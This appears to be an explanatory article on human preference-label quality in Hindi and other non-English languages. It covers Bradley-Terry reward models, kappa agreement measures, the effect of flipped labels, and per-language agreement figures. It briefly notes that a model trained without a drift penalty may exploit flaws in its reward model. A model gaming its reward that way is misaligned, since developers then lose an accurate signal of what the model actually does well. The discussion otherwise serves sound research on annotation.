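# Human annotation quality in non-English languages and the use of experts to improve preference data

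## How a preference label is made in a language other than English

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it first on a vast collection of text, then on example answers. The model may still be unhelpful or unsafe at that point, so they add a stage that relies on human judgement. This stage usually uses preference labels. A preference label is a record of which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better, often with a grade for how much better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey of the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

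Most of these labels concern English text, but speakers of Hindi, Thai and Indonesian use the same models. A good answer in Hindi depends partly on things English lacks, such as three levels of politeness in the word for "you". An annotator (a person who gives labels) with weak Hindi may miss them. Anyone who trains a model for those languages therefore has a practical reason to ask how good the labels are outside English and whether experts improve them.

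### One Hindi prompt, from question to training

Suppose a tenant in Lucknow asks a chatbot, in Hindi, to write a short message asking his elderly landlord for one more week to pay the rent. A developer who wants a label for this prompt first needs two responses, either from two models or from one model that answers twice. The model that produces them is called the response writer. Response A addresses the landlord as *aap*, the respectful form, and sounds like a note a neighbour might send. Response B uses *tum*, the form for friends and younger relatives, and opens with a word-for-word Hindi translation of "I hope this message finds you well".

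An annotator then reads the two answers side by side without knowing which model wrote which. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public version of this step on a French government website. A visitor types any prompt, reads two anonymous answers, continues the conversation if they like, and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that a brand's reputation cannot sway it. Paid projects often ask for the strength of the preference too; Meta's annotators for its Llama 3 models chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Our annotator picks A and marks it "better", and this record is the label.

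The developer next uses many thousands of labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives A a chance of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,\text{winner}) - r(x,\text{loser}))$ over all the labels. Training on the Hindi pair raises A's score relative to B's, and if many annotators favour *aap*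 in such cases, the reward model learns to score the respectful form higher. If annotators cannot tell the difference, their choices split at random on that point and the reward model learns nothing about register.

In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts and the developer adjusts it towards higher scores. As Liu and colleagues set out, the usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty,

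$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $y$ is a response from the model $\pi$ in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the two have drifted apart. The number $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. Without some such price the model may exploit flaws in the reward model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the labelled pairs themselves. It needs the same labels.

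Training of this kind can also remove behavior that the reward doesn't cover. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a model from the company Gnani.AI that was trained for English and eight Indian languages on rewards for tasks such as mathematics. None of those rewards required an answer in the language of the request. On Indian-language questions that required extracting an answer from a passage, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Accuracy roughly doubled on the answers the model still gave in the right script, so it had probably not lost the ability to read the languages. These rewards came from automatic checks rather than preference labels, but a reward model that fails to measure some feature of good Hindi leaves the same kind of gap.

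### Where language skill enters, and what "expert" means

Annotators can choose only among the responses that the response writer provides. If both responses had used *tum*, even the best annotator could not have recorded a preference for *aap*. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) documented the same limit for values. They sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 models. In 60 to 80% of cases, the set contained no response that leaned towards tradition or security, although many people in all five countries they surveyed preferred such responses.

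Something similar probably holds for wording. *I play of the cello* (2026), a study of how constructions from one language carry over into a model's use of another, found that English-centric models generally favour native constructions more strongly in English than in other languages. These models also had similar preferences, with rank correlations of about 0.76 to 0.84 (1 would mean an identical order), compared with 0.36 to 0.64 between them and models with a different main language. Responses from two English-centric models may therefore share the same foreign turn of phrase, leaving the annotator no difference in phrasing to judge. This is an inference, since the study measured models' preferences among constructions and did not examine annotation pairs.

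Annotators also need skill to compare responses. Written guidelines can cover crude failures. For example, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told annotators to penalise responses in the wrong language. But no guideline can list every case where *tum* would offend a landlord.

Someone then has to check the comparisons. Projects include gold items, which are tasks whose correct label the organisers already know, and send disputed pairs to adjudication, where another person, usually more expert, decides. Zhang and colleagues used a training phase, attention tests and human audits of annotators' written reasons. An attention test will catch someone who clicks at random, but neither the test nor a checker whose Hindi is no better will catch a careful annotator who sincerely thinks *tum* is fine.

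People in the field use "expert" for two different things. An expert annotator is a person selected for proven skill in the language, such as a linguist, a translator, or a native speaker who has passed a test. A language-specialised model is trained mostly on text in the target language, or in languages other than English, whereas a general model is trained for all uses at once, usually on mostly English text. Meta's "multilingual expert" for Llama 3 was a language-specialised model. Evidence for one kind of expert does not carry over to the other, because a translator who carefully compares two clumsy responses cannot make them less clumsy, and a model that writes excellent Hindi does not help an annotator who reads it badly.

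### Measuring whether annotators agree

For most preference pairs nobody holds an answer key, so projects give the same pair to two or more annotators and see how often they match. The share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label is their raw agreement. It flatters them, because two people who toss coins will also match half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that chance would produce:

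$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To get $p_e$, multiply the two annotators' rates of choosing A, do the same for B, and add the results. Perfect agreement gives 1 and pure chance gives 0. The correction can be large. Take 100 pairs on which two annotators agree 80 times:

| | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
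|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks A half the time | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Each picks A 80% of the time | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.375 |

The lower figure can arise when response A always comes from the same, stronger model. If the organisers shuffle which response appears as A, each annotator will pick A about half the time, and the same judgements will give a kappa of 0.60. Two projects' kappas are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each ordered the responses in its pairs.

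Where annotators also grade the strength of a preference, plain kappa treats a near miss like a flat contradiction. The quadratic-weighted form charges each disagreement the square of its distance on the scale:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance observed}}{\text{average squared distance expected by chance}}$$

On a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), weighted kappa penalizes disagreement by the squared difference between the two labels, so +2 and +3 get a penalty of 1, while −3 and +3 get 36. This suits preference data only up to a point. Labels of −1 and +1 get a penalty of 4, the same as +1 and +3, even though only the first two annotators disagree about which response is better. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when annotators often disagree about the winner in close pairs, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses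 the winner.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, who can differ from one pair of responses to the next. For each pair of responses, it calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree (if two of three annotators choose A, one of the three annotator pairs agrees), then averages that share over the dataset. The chance term is based on how often each option appears across all the labels, and the final formula is the same as Cohen's.

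Kappa and raw agreement can give very different impressions of the same judgements. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an LLM judge, meaning a language model that compares responses in place of a person, with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 samples per language. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. After the researchers excluded every comparison that either side had called a tie, the judge and the speaker picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. Chance correction explains only part of that gap (90% agreement on an evenly split two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.80), and the ties probably account for most of the rest. None of these measures tests correctness, since two annotators with the same gap in their knowledge of Hindi can agree on the wrong response.

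### How little human preference data exists outside English

The Cohere paper *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) called high-quality preference data "virtually non-existent in many languages". Meta, a large developer, reported the same year that 81.99% of the human comparisons behind Llama 3 were general English and 5.19% were multilingual, with coding, reasoning and tool use making up the rest. That is nearly sixteen general English comparisons for each multilingual one, and the multilingual comparisons covered several languages.

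Newer collections look better, at least for some languages.

| Human preference data | Comparisons | Share outside English |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022), count by Zhang and colleagues | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM (2024), count by Zhang and colleagues | 27,172 | 1% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 40,476 | 19.9%, in 13 languages |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 233,319 | 66% |
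| compar:IA, Termignon and colleagues | over 250,000 votes | about 89% of the data is French |

These open datasets don't show what mix commercial developers now use in private. They also concentrate on a few big languages. Meta's Community Alignment covers English, Hindi, French, Italian and Portuguese. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference includes neither Hindi nor Thai, and its Indonesian share works out to about 170 samples. Indonesian has over 200 million speakers, yet *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset as the first fully human-authored preference dataset in the language to span several subject areas. *CAPO* (2025) lists four earlier efforts to build multilingual preference data and reports that none had released its dataset.

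Where human labels are lacking, developers use LLM judges. For *JAI-1* (2025), a Thai-centred model, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o score five candidate answers per prompt and built 7,893 Thai pairs from the scores. In an experiment they did not release, Raj and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash to label 98,744 pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. A Hindi or Thai preference label may therefore involve no Hindi or Thai speaker. *CAPO* instead uses professional corrections of machine translation, treating the corrected sentence as the winner and the raw machine output as the loser. Every pair therefore draws on human language skill, but the pairs cover only translation into eight languages, which do not include Hindi or Thai.

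### Why translated English labels are a poor substitute

The cheapest way to get Hindi labels is to translate English ones. *MPO* (2025), which presents a method for making models safer in many languages, took pairs of English responses to harmful prompts, translated the prompts and responses with Google Translate, and kept the same response as the preferred one in every language.

The annotator compared the responses before they were translated, so any translation errors came in after the comparison and may affect the preferred response as easily as the rejected one. Even a correct translation tends towards translationese, which is grammatical text that keeps the wording and patterns of the source language. If both responses have it, the label doesn't indicate which is better Hindi, but DPO will still train the model to imitate the preferred response, including its stiff phrasing. *Lost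 in Literalism* (2025) offers evidence that models learn translationese from their training data. Models trained on reference translations that GPT-4 had polished produced more natural translations than models trained on the unpolished ones. The paper studied ordinary training on example translations, so the finding applies to preference training only by analogy.

*M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found that their performance differed significantly between English and the other languages, and was better when the translations were better. Better translation may not be the cause, because languages with good machine translation also tend to have more text of every kind.

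Dang and colleagues tried to make use of translationese. For each prompt, they paired an English answer, machine-translated into the target language, with an answer that a second model had written directly in that language. A reward model, rather than a human speaker, ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. Some of the 91% must reflect the difference between the two models, because the direct answers came from a model with explicit multilingual training and the translated ones from a model proficient mainly in English. Dang and colleagues also object that repeatedly translating the same pairs adds languages but no new preferences, and this objection does not depend on the 91% figure.

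Translation also cannot supply the questions that people ask in their own language. Wiyono and colleagues complain that datasets derived from English often lack cultural as well as linguistic authenticity. The tenant's note to his landlord is an example, since the English original would not require a choice between *aap* and *tum*. Translated labels are easiest to justify when the two responses differ in substance. A refusal to help with a crime is still a refusal in clumsy Hindi, so relying on the English winner is probably far safer for a method like *MPO* than for a developer who wants a model to write well.

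## What annotators' errors do to a reward model

When an annotator with weak Hindi picks the wrong message for the landlord, the label looks the same as a correct one, and the reward model trains on it. The harm depends on whether such errors are random or systematic. Random errors are simpler to analyze, since a few lines of algebra give their effect.

### Random errors shrink every preference

Take Hindi messages to elderly strangers, in pairs where one response says *aap* and the other *tum*. Suppose error-free labels would favour *aap* in a share $p$ of the pairs, and annotators name the wrong winner at a flip rate $e$, whatever the pair contains. A label can then favour *aap* for two reasons: *aap* was better and the annotator got it right, or *tum* was better and the annotator slipped. Adding the two gives the share the developer sees. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences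 Flip*, state the formula for the general case where $e$ varies from pair to pair; with a constant $e$ it is

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the labels favour *aap* in 74% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a share $p$ implies a score gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly therefore gives *aap* a lead of 1.05 points, compared with 2.20 if the labels had no errors.

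Subtracting one half from each side gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. Every preference moves towards an even split, and none crosses it as long as $e$ is below 50%. Random errors therefore leave the winner in place and cut its lead, most of all where people agree most strongly:

| Error-free share for *aap* | Gap | Share and gap at a 5% flip rate | Share and gap at a 20% flip rate |
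|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 54.5%, 0.18 | 53%, 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 68%, 0.75 | 62%, 0.49 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 86%, 1.82 | 74%, 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 94.1%, 2.77 | 79.4%, 1.35 |

A smaller lead also takes more labels to detect. For a nearly even preference, the share observed in $n$ labels has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ at any flip rate, but a flip rate of $e$ shrinks the lead by the factor $1-2e$. To keep the same ratio of lead to standard error, $n$ must grow as $1/(1-2e)^2$, which means 1.23 times as many labels at a 5% flip rate and 2.78 times as many at 20%. For a lopsided preference, a few labels are enough to identify the winner, but measuring the size of the lead requires an even larger increase in labels (about 5.9 times as many for a 90% preference at a 20% flip rate, even if the developer knows that rate).

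### When one language has more errors than another

Suppose a single reward model learns from English labels with a 5% flip rate and Hindi labels with a 20% flip rate. Hindi needs 2.25 times as many labels as English to reach the same precision on close preferences, but it usually has far fewer.

The second problem is that the same 90% preference produces a lead of 1.82 points in English but only 1.05 in Hindi, and more labels would not fix this. If the penalty for drifting, $\tau$, is 1, a perfectly optimized final training step would multiply the odds of the better response over the worse by 6.1 in English and 2.8 in Hindi. With error-free labels, it would multiply them by 9 in both. Training therefore favors good responses less strongly in Hindi, even though speakers of the two languages have equally strong preferences. A real reward model shares what it learns across languages, so some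 of the English lead may carry over to Hindi.

Error rates differ by language in at least one related kind of data, the labels for dialogue systems that carry out tasks. In *Benchmarks Underestimate the Readiness of Multi-lingual Dialogue Agents* (2024), automatic scoring showed a gap of 24.7 points between the best and worst languages. The gap narrowed to about 11 points once the researchers allowed for wrong labels and for questions with several right answers.

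A developer who knows the flip rate $e$ can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard correction for DPO, which subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels from the training loss and divides by $1-2e$. The guide's rule of thumb is that most annotation noise falls between 5 and 20%. But the rate has to be right for each language. If the developer applied the average of 12.5% to both, the 90% preference would come out as 98% in English and 82% in Hindi. Even the right correction restores only the size of the lead, so Hindi would still need its extra labels.

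Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use a method that doesn't require knowing the annotators' error rate. They learn a weight for each training example from its effect on performance on a small trusted set. Using 155,577 votes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, they trained a weighted reward model that had a 15% lower loss on unseen science, mathematics and coding comparisons than an unweighted one. A developer could in principle treat Hindi labels as a noisy source in the same way, but would need a trusted set of several thousand Hindi comparisons. Building that set would be a sensible use of expert annotators.

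### What a second and third opinion buy

Some projects give each pair to three annotators and keep the majority choice. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If annotators make errors independently and each flips 20% of labels, a majority vote of three lowers the flip rate to 10.4%, and a vote of five lowers it to 5.8%. Voting helps less skilled annotators less. Three people who are each right 60% of the time reach only 64.8% accuracy together, and if each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers their accuracy to 35.2%.

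Those votes also use up labels. At a 20% flip rate, 30,000 labels on 30,000 different pairs carry about as much information on close preferences as 10,800 error-free labels. The same number of labels used as three votes on each of 10,000 pairs carries about as much as 6,300. If new pairs are cheap to generate, one label per pair seems better for training. Repeated labels are worth collecting for gold items and test sets, where each answer has to be right, and for showing the developer how often annotators disagree.

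All of this assumes independent errors. Suppose three annotators with weak Hindi paste both messages to the landlord into the same translation tool. It turns the stiff opening of response B back into "I hope this message finds you well", which is good English, and translates both *aap* and *tum* as "you". All three may then prefer B for the same bad reason. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time and half of those errors come from the tool and affect everyone at once, a majority of three is right 86.9% of the time, and adding more annotators who use the same tool cannot raise that above 90%. If all the errors come from the tool, a majority of three is no more accurate than a single annotator.

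*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' factual errors, used a procedure that carries some of this risk. The lead annotator labelled responses that Gemini 3.5 Flash had translated into English, and annotators in other languages started from those labels and checked them against the originals. Native speakers sometimes changed them. For example, both German annotators would have rejected labels that counted "vivid" and "practical" as praise, because the German words *bildhafte* and *praxisnah* did not read that way to them. Two less confident readers of German might have left the labels alone and so agreed with each other. The labels were for types of response rather than preferences, and the study did not measure how often annotators made the same errors.

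Shared bias can do serious damage even when the overall flip rate is low. If stiff, translated openings decide 5% of Hindi pairs, and annotators choose wrongly in 80% of those but make no other mistakes, the overall flip rate is 4%, lower than the English rate above. But for that 5% of pairs $1-2e$ is negative, and a 90% preference for the natural opening becomes a 1.05-point lead for the stiff one. Collecting more labels with the same bias reinforces this error in the reward model.

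Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose such errors either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 fluent English speakers choose between responses. On some trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They did not object in 91% of 200 such trials, and many wrote a justification for the rejected response.

### Disagreement without error

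Two annotators can also disagree when neither is wrong. Many people in Lucknow say *ham* (literally "we") for "I", where a speaker from Delhi would usually say *main*. Annotators from the two cities may prefer different versions of the tenant's note, and each is right about how people talk in their own city.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

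| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
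| Refusals | One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers flaws in the responses that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did, so it comes closest to annotator error. Most of the other disagreement comes from differences in taste or from vague prompts. Sorting the causes was partly a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers labelled the same new pairs, their kappa was just under 0.6. None of the ten causes concerns dialect or command of the language. Hindi data would need a row for each, and the other shares would probably change.

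Majority voting exaggerates differences of taste. If 60% of annotators prefer *main*, a vote of three picks it 64.8% of the time, and the implied lead grows from 0.41 points to 0.61. The reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on majority labels also favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones. When used to identify the pairs on which people had split, these models did slightly worse than chance (0.46 and 0.48, where guessing gives 0.5). Training on every individual label did not help. A model that predicted a spread of scores for each response reached 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy, so the disagreement contains information that a single score leaves out. An expert annotator can judge whether *tum* would offend the landlord, but can't settle the choice between *ham* and *main*, because it is a matter of taste.

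### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Several groups have tested the effect of label errors by swapping winners and losers in existing datasets. An early study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), flipped 30% of labels in four datasets. Reward models of up to 7 billion parameters kept 79 to 95% of their peak accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards one half, as the algebra implies. The retained accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would keep 77% of the peak for a model that peaks at 65%.

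Wu measured accuracy and score gaps separately, training two reward models on 160,800 English pairs from HH-RLHF with 0 to 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap halved at 16% swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger, compared with the 25% that the formula gives for nearly even pairs. The correlation between the smaller model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swapped, which suggests that noise also made it rely more on length as a crude shortcut. Wu then used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained on 50% swapped labels did no better than random choice, as judged by the clean model, although its own scores for its picks kept rising with the number of responses.

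In *PaTaRM* (2025), an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also fell to chance when 50% of labels were flipped, but flipping 10 to 20% raised the peak score of the paper's own method. *PaTaRM* attributes this gain to noise breaking up superficial shortcuts. Wu's length result suggests the opposite, so counting on a benefit would be unwise.

Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu tested the extreme case by swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal. The smaller model then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the same model trained on clean data, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. Annotators with weak Hindi would presumably also make mistakes on subtle pairs, but they would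 be guessing on most of them, so they would get some right, whereas Wu reversed every one.

Xu and colleagues flipped preference labels at rates that depended on features such as response length. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI ratings, accuracy fell from 68% with no added flips to 52% with 40% of labels flipped. On a second dataset, HH_Golden, flipping 10% of labels cut the model's win rate against its starting point from 87% to 34%. *PLC-DPO* (2026) explains that the preferred responses in HH_Golden come from a stronger writer, so a flipped label teaches the model to imitate the weaker one. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, the standard correction for uniform flips gave 48% accuracy, worse than no correction, while Xu and colleagues' method, which estimates a flip rate for each pair, gave 71%. Their method had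 an advantage because it looked for errors linked to length, and the simulated errors partly followed length, whereas errors from annotators who don't know honorifics would not.

Bias in how people use a rating scale may harm a reward model less than random errors do. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.843 on the RewardBench test with clean labels and 0.757 after the researchers replaced half of them at random. With systematic shifts in the grades, it scored between 0.808 and 0.846. Such shifts probably don't change which response wins in most comparisons, so the result is only weak evidence about annotators who share a preference for the wrong response.

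More data does seem to help against random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels but fitted it less closely, and the researchers suspect that the noise needs more samples to average out.

### The gap outside English

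These experiments used wholly or mostly English data, as do newer ones such as *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), which flips up to 40% of the labels in three English datasets. No published study appears to have added known errors to preference labels in another language and measured the trained model in that language. The algebra applies to any language, but the measured tolerances for label errors may not, because a model that starts out weaker in Hindi, for example, could depend more on each label.

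*CAPO* offers only indirect evidence on this question. Its training method gives more weight to clear preferences, on the grounds that multilingual comparisons are noisier, and it picked the preferred response more accurately than DPO in every language tested except English. But *CAPO* did not inject errors to measure their effect. It also gives another reason why the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses can be small, which is that models split text in some languages into more pieces, and this changes the scores DPO computes. A small gap in Hindi therefore does not prove that the Hindi annotators were careless.

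Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, studied the natural inconsistency of an LLM judge. GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages five times, with the order shuffled. Only 8.4% of the top responses came first every time. A model trained on the most consistently ranked half of the prompts matched or beat one trained on all of them in five of six test languages. Repeated ranking filters out random error, but not faults that GPT-4 overlooks every time. GPT-4-Turbo, a closely related model, graded the results and may overlook the same faults.

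## How far annotators agree in each language

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has one of the few published agreement figures for preference labels outside English. Its multilingual part contains 8,063 samples in 13 languages, and three to five annotators independently rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to +3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.857 for these labels. The three English-language subsets reached 0.894 for science and technology, 0.896 for general prompts and 0.897 for code.

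HelpSteer3-Preference required science annotators to have a relevant degree and code annotators to have work experience in software engineering, while multilingual annotators needed to be fluent in the language. Fluency is a modest requirement for an expert annotator, and agreement of 0.857 looks very good for people selected that way.

### What filtering does to the figure

Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated these kappas after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair of responses, they kept only the three labels closest to one another. They then dropped the pair if those three labels differed by more than two points, or if any annotator had called both responses invalid.

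Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. Two prefer the first response and three prefer the second, so two annotators picked at random disagree about which is better 60% of the time. The average squared distance between their scores is 6.6. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2. The three remaining annotators all prefer the second response, and the average squared distance falls to 0.67. The pair of responses enters the dataset with their rounded average score, 2.

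The same rules determine what a reward model can learn about disagreement. The three labels kept for a pair can include both signs only if they are all −1 or +1, because −1 and +2 are three points apart. Their average then rounds to 0, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues exclude pairs with a score of 0 from reward-model training. The three annotators whose labels are kept therefore agree about the winner in every training pair, however much the original five differed. Apart from those near-ties, the published kappa measures only how well these three agree about the strength of a preference.

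*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, gives some idea of how much such steps raise agreement. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses to English prompts for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, had people review every annotation at least twice, removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and kept the three closest of up to five ratings. It rose to 0.791 after the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which ratings still differed by more than two points. By then the team and its vendor had discarded about half of all the annotations.

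That last cut raised agreement by 0.085, about twice the gap between the multilingual and English subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference. If the filter removed somewhat more pairs from one subset than from the other, it could have created the gap that Wang, Zeng and colleagues published, or hidden a larger one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on HelpSteer2, calculated a weighted kappa of 0.389 across all of its annotations, including those missing from the public dataset. The published figure for HelpSteer2-Preference, which adds direct comparisons of two responses to the same collection, is 0.878. The 0.878 measures agreement on those comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had only ratings, so they subtracted each annotator's rating of one response from the rating of the other, and the result includes the errors in both ratings. Because the two calculations use different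 labels, filtering can't account for the whole gap between the figures.

They also examined MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair directly, and found a kappa of 0.268 with everyone's labels included. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Low agreement before filtering is therefore normal in English too. A Hindi project that reports 0.4 on its raw labels may have annotators as good as those in an English project that reports 0.88 after filtering.

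### Whether language explains the gap in HelpSteer3-Preference

The multilingual subset differs from the English ones in more than language. A company called Translated supplied its annotators, while Scale AI supplied those for English. Its prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared before April 2023, while the general and science prompts came from a newer collection. Its labels cluster near a tie, whereas those in the English subsets cluster around −2 and +2.

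Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for this hedging. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or the older prompts may have been so easy that the responses hardly differed. Neither reason explains the labels well alone. HelpSteer2-Preference labels cluster near a tie even though the dataset builds on a collection by Scale AI's annotators. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their labels cluster at −2 and +2.

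Hedged labels lower weighted kappa even when annotators are just as close to one another. For two annotators with the same spread of labels, the squared distance expected by chance is twice the variance, so a narrower spread means a smaller divisor in the formula. Multiplying back gives an estimate of how far apart the annotators actually were:

| Subset | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of labels | Estimated average squared distance |
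|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 2.042 | 0.87 |
| Science and technology | 0.894 | 2.056 | 0.90 |
| Code | 0.897 | 1.923 | 0.76 |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 1.700 | 0.83 |

The multilingual annotators agreed with each other about as closely as the English ones did. The standard deviations describe merged labels rather than individual ones, but correcting for this raises all four estimates only a little and keeps their order. The lower kappa therefore isn't evidence of extra disagreement in other languages. The multilingual annotators may still have judged poorly, since someone who can't tell which of two Polish answers reads better will also hedge.

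The figure of 0.857 also pools 13 languages. Chinese, with simplified and traditional script combined, makes up 30.2% of the samples, while Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian together make up 9.1%. If kappa averaged in proportion to sample size, agreement could be 0.50 in those four languages and 0.89, the English level, in the other nine, and the pooled figure would still be 0.857. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from it about agreement in Indonesian.

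### Figures for single languages

Separate agreement figures for each language are rare for preference labels. *CARE* (2025) comes close to providing them. It collected preferences on cultural questions from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, then invited more native speakers to check them. It reports high correlations between annotators across five cultural categories. Correlation is unaffected if one annotator scores everything a point lower than another, so these results can't be converted into kappas.

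Most agreement figures for individual languages come from related tasks, in which annotators classify or rate one text at a time. These figures can show whether annotators agree less in some languages than in others, but not what kappa to expect from preference labels.

*METAL* (2024), a set of human ratings for testing LLM judges in ten languages, includes whether a text sounds right to a native speaker, the question closest to the tenant's note. *MEDAL* (2025) covers the quality of chatbot conversations. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), annotators labeled tweets as positive, neutral or negative. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) both deal with hate speech. The first had three annotators for each tweet, and the second used three categories.

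Overlapping teams built two large collections of tweets in African languages, both labelled by native speakers. *AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) covers sentiment in 14 languages, and *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) covers hateful and abusive language in 15.

| Collection | What annotators judged | Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
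| *METAL* | Does the text sound right to a native speaker? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.73 | From 0.64 (Bengali) to 0.97 (Russian) |
| *MEDAL* | Overall quality of a dialogue | Share of ratings within one point | 84% | Portuguese 82%, French 76%, Chinese 68% |
| *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* | Sentiment | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | Polish 0.57, Bulgarian 0.37, German 0.34, Albanian 0.13 |
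| *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* | Hate speech or not | Fleiss' kappa | 0.83 | Spanish 0.82, Urdu 0.80 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Hate, offensive or neutral | Fleiss' kappa | | From 0.36 to 0.65, all languages |
| *AfriSenti* | Sentiment | Free-marginal kappa | | From 0.20 (Oromo) to 0.66 (Hausa) |
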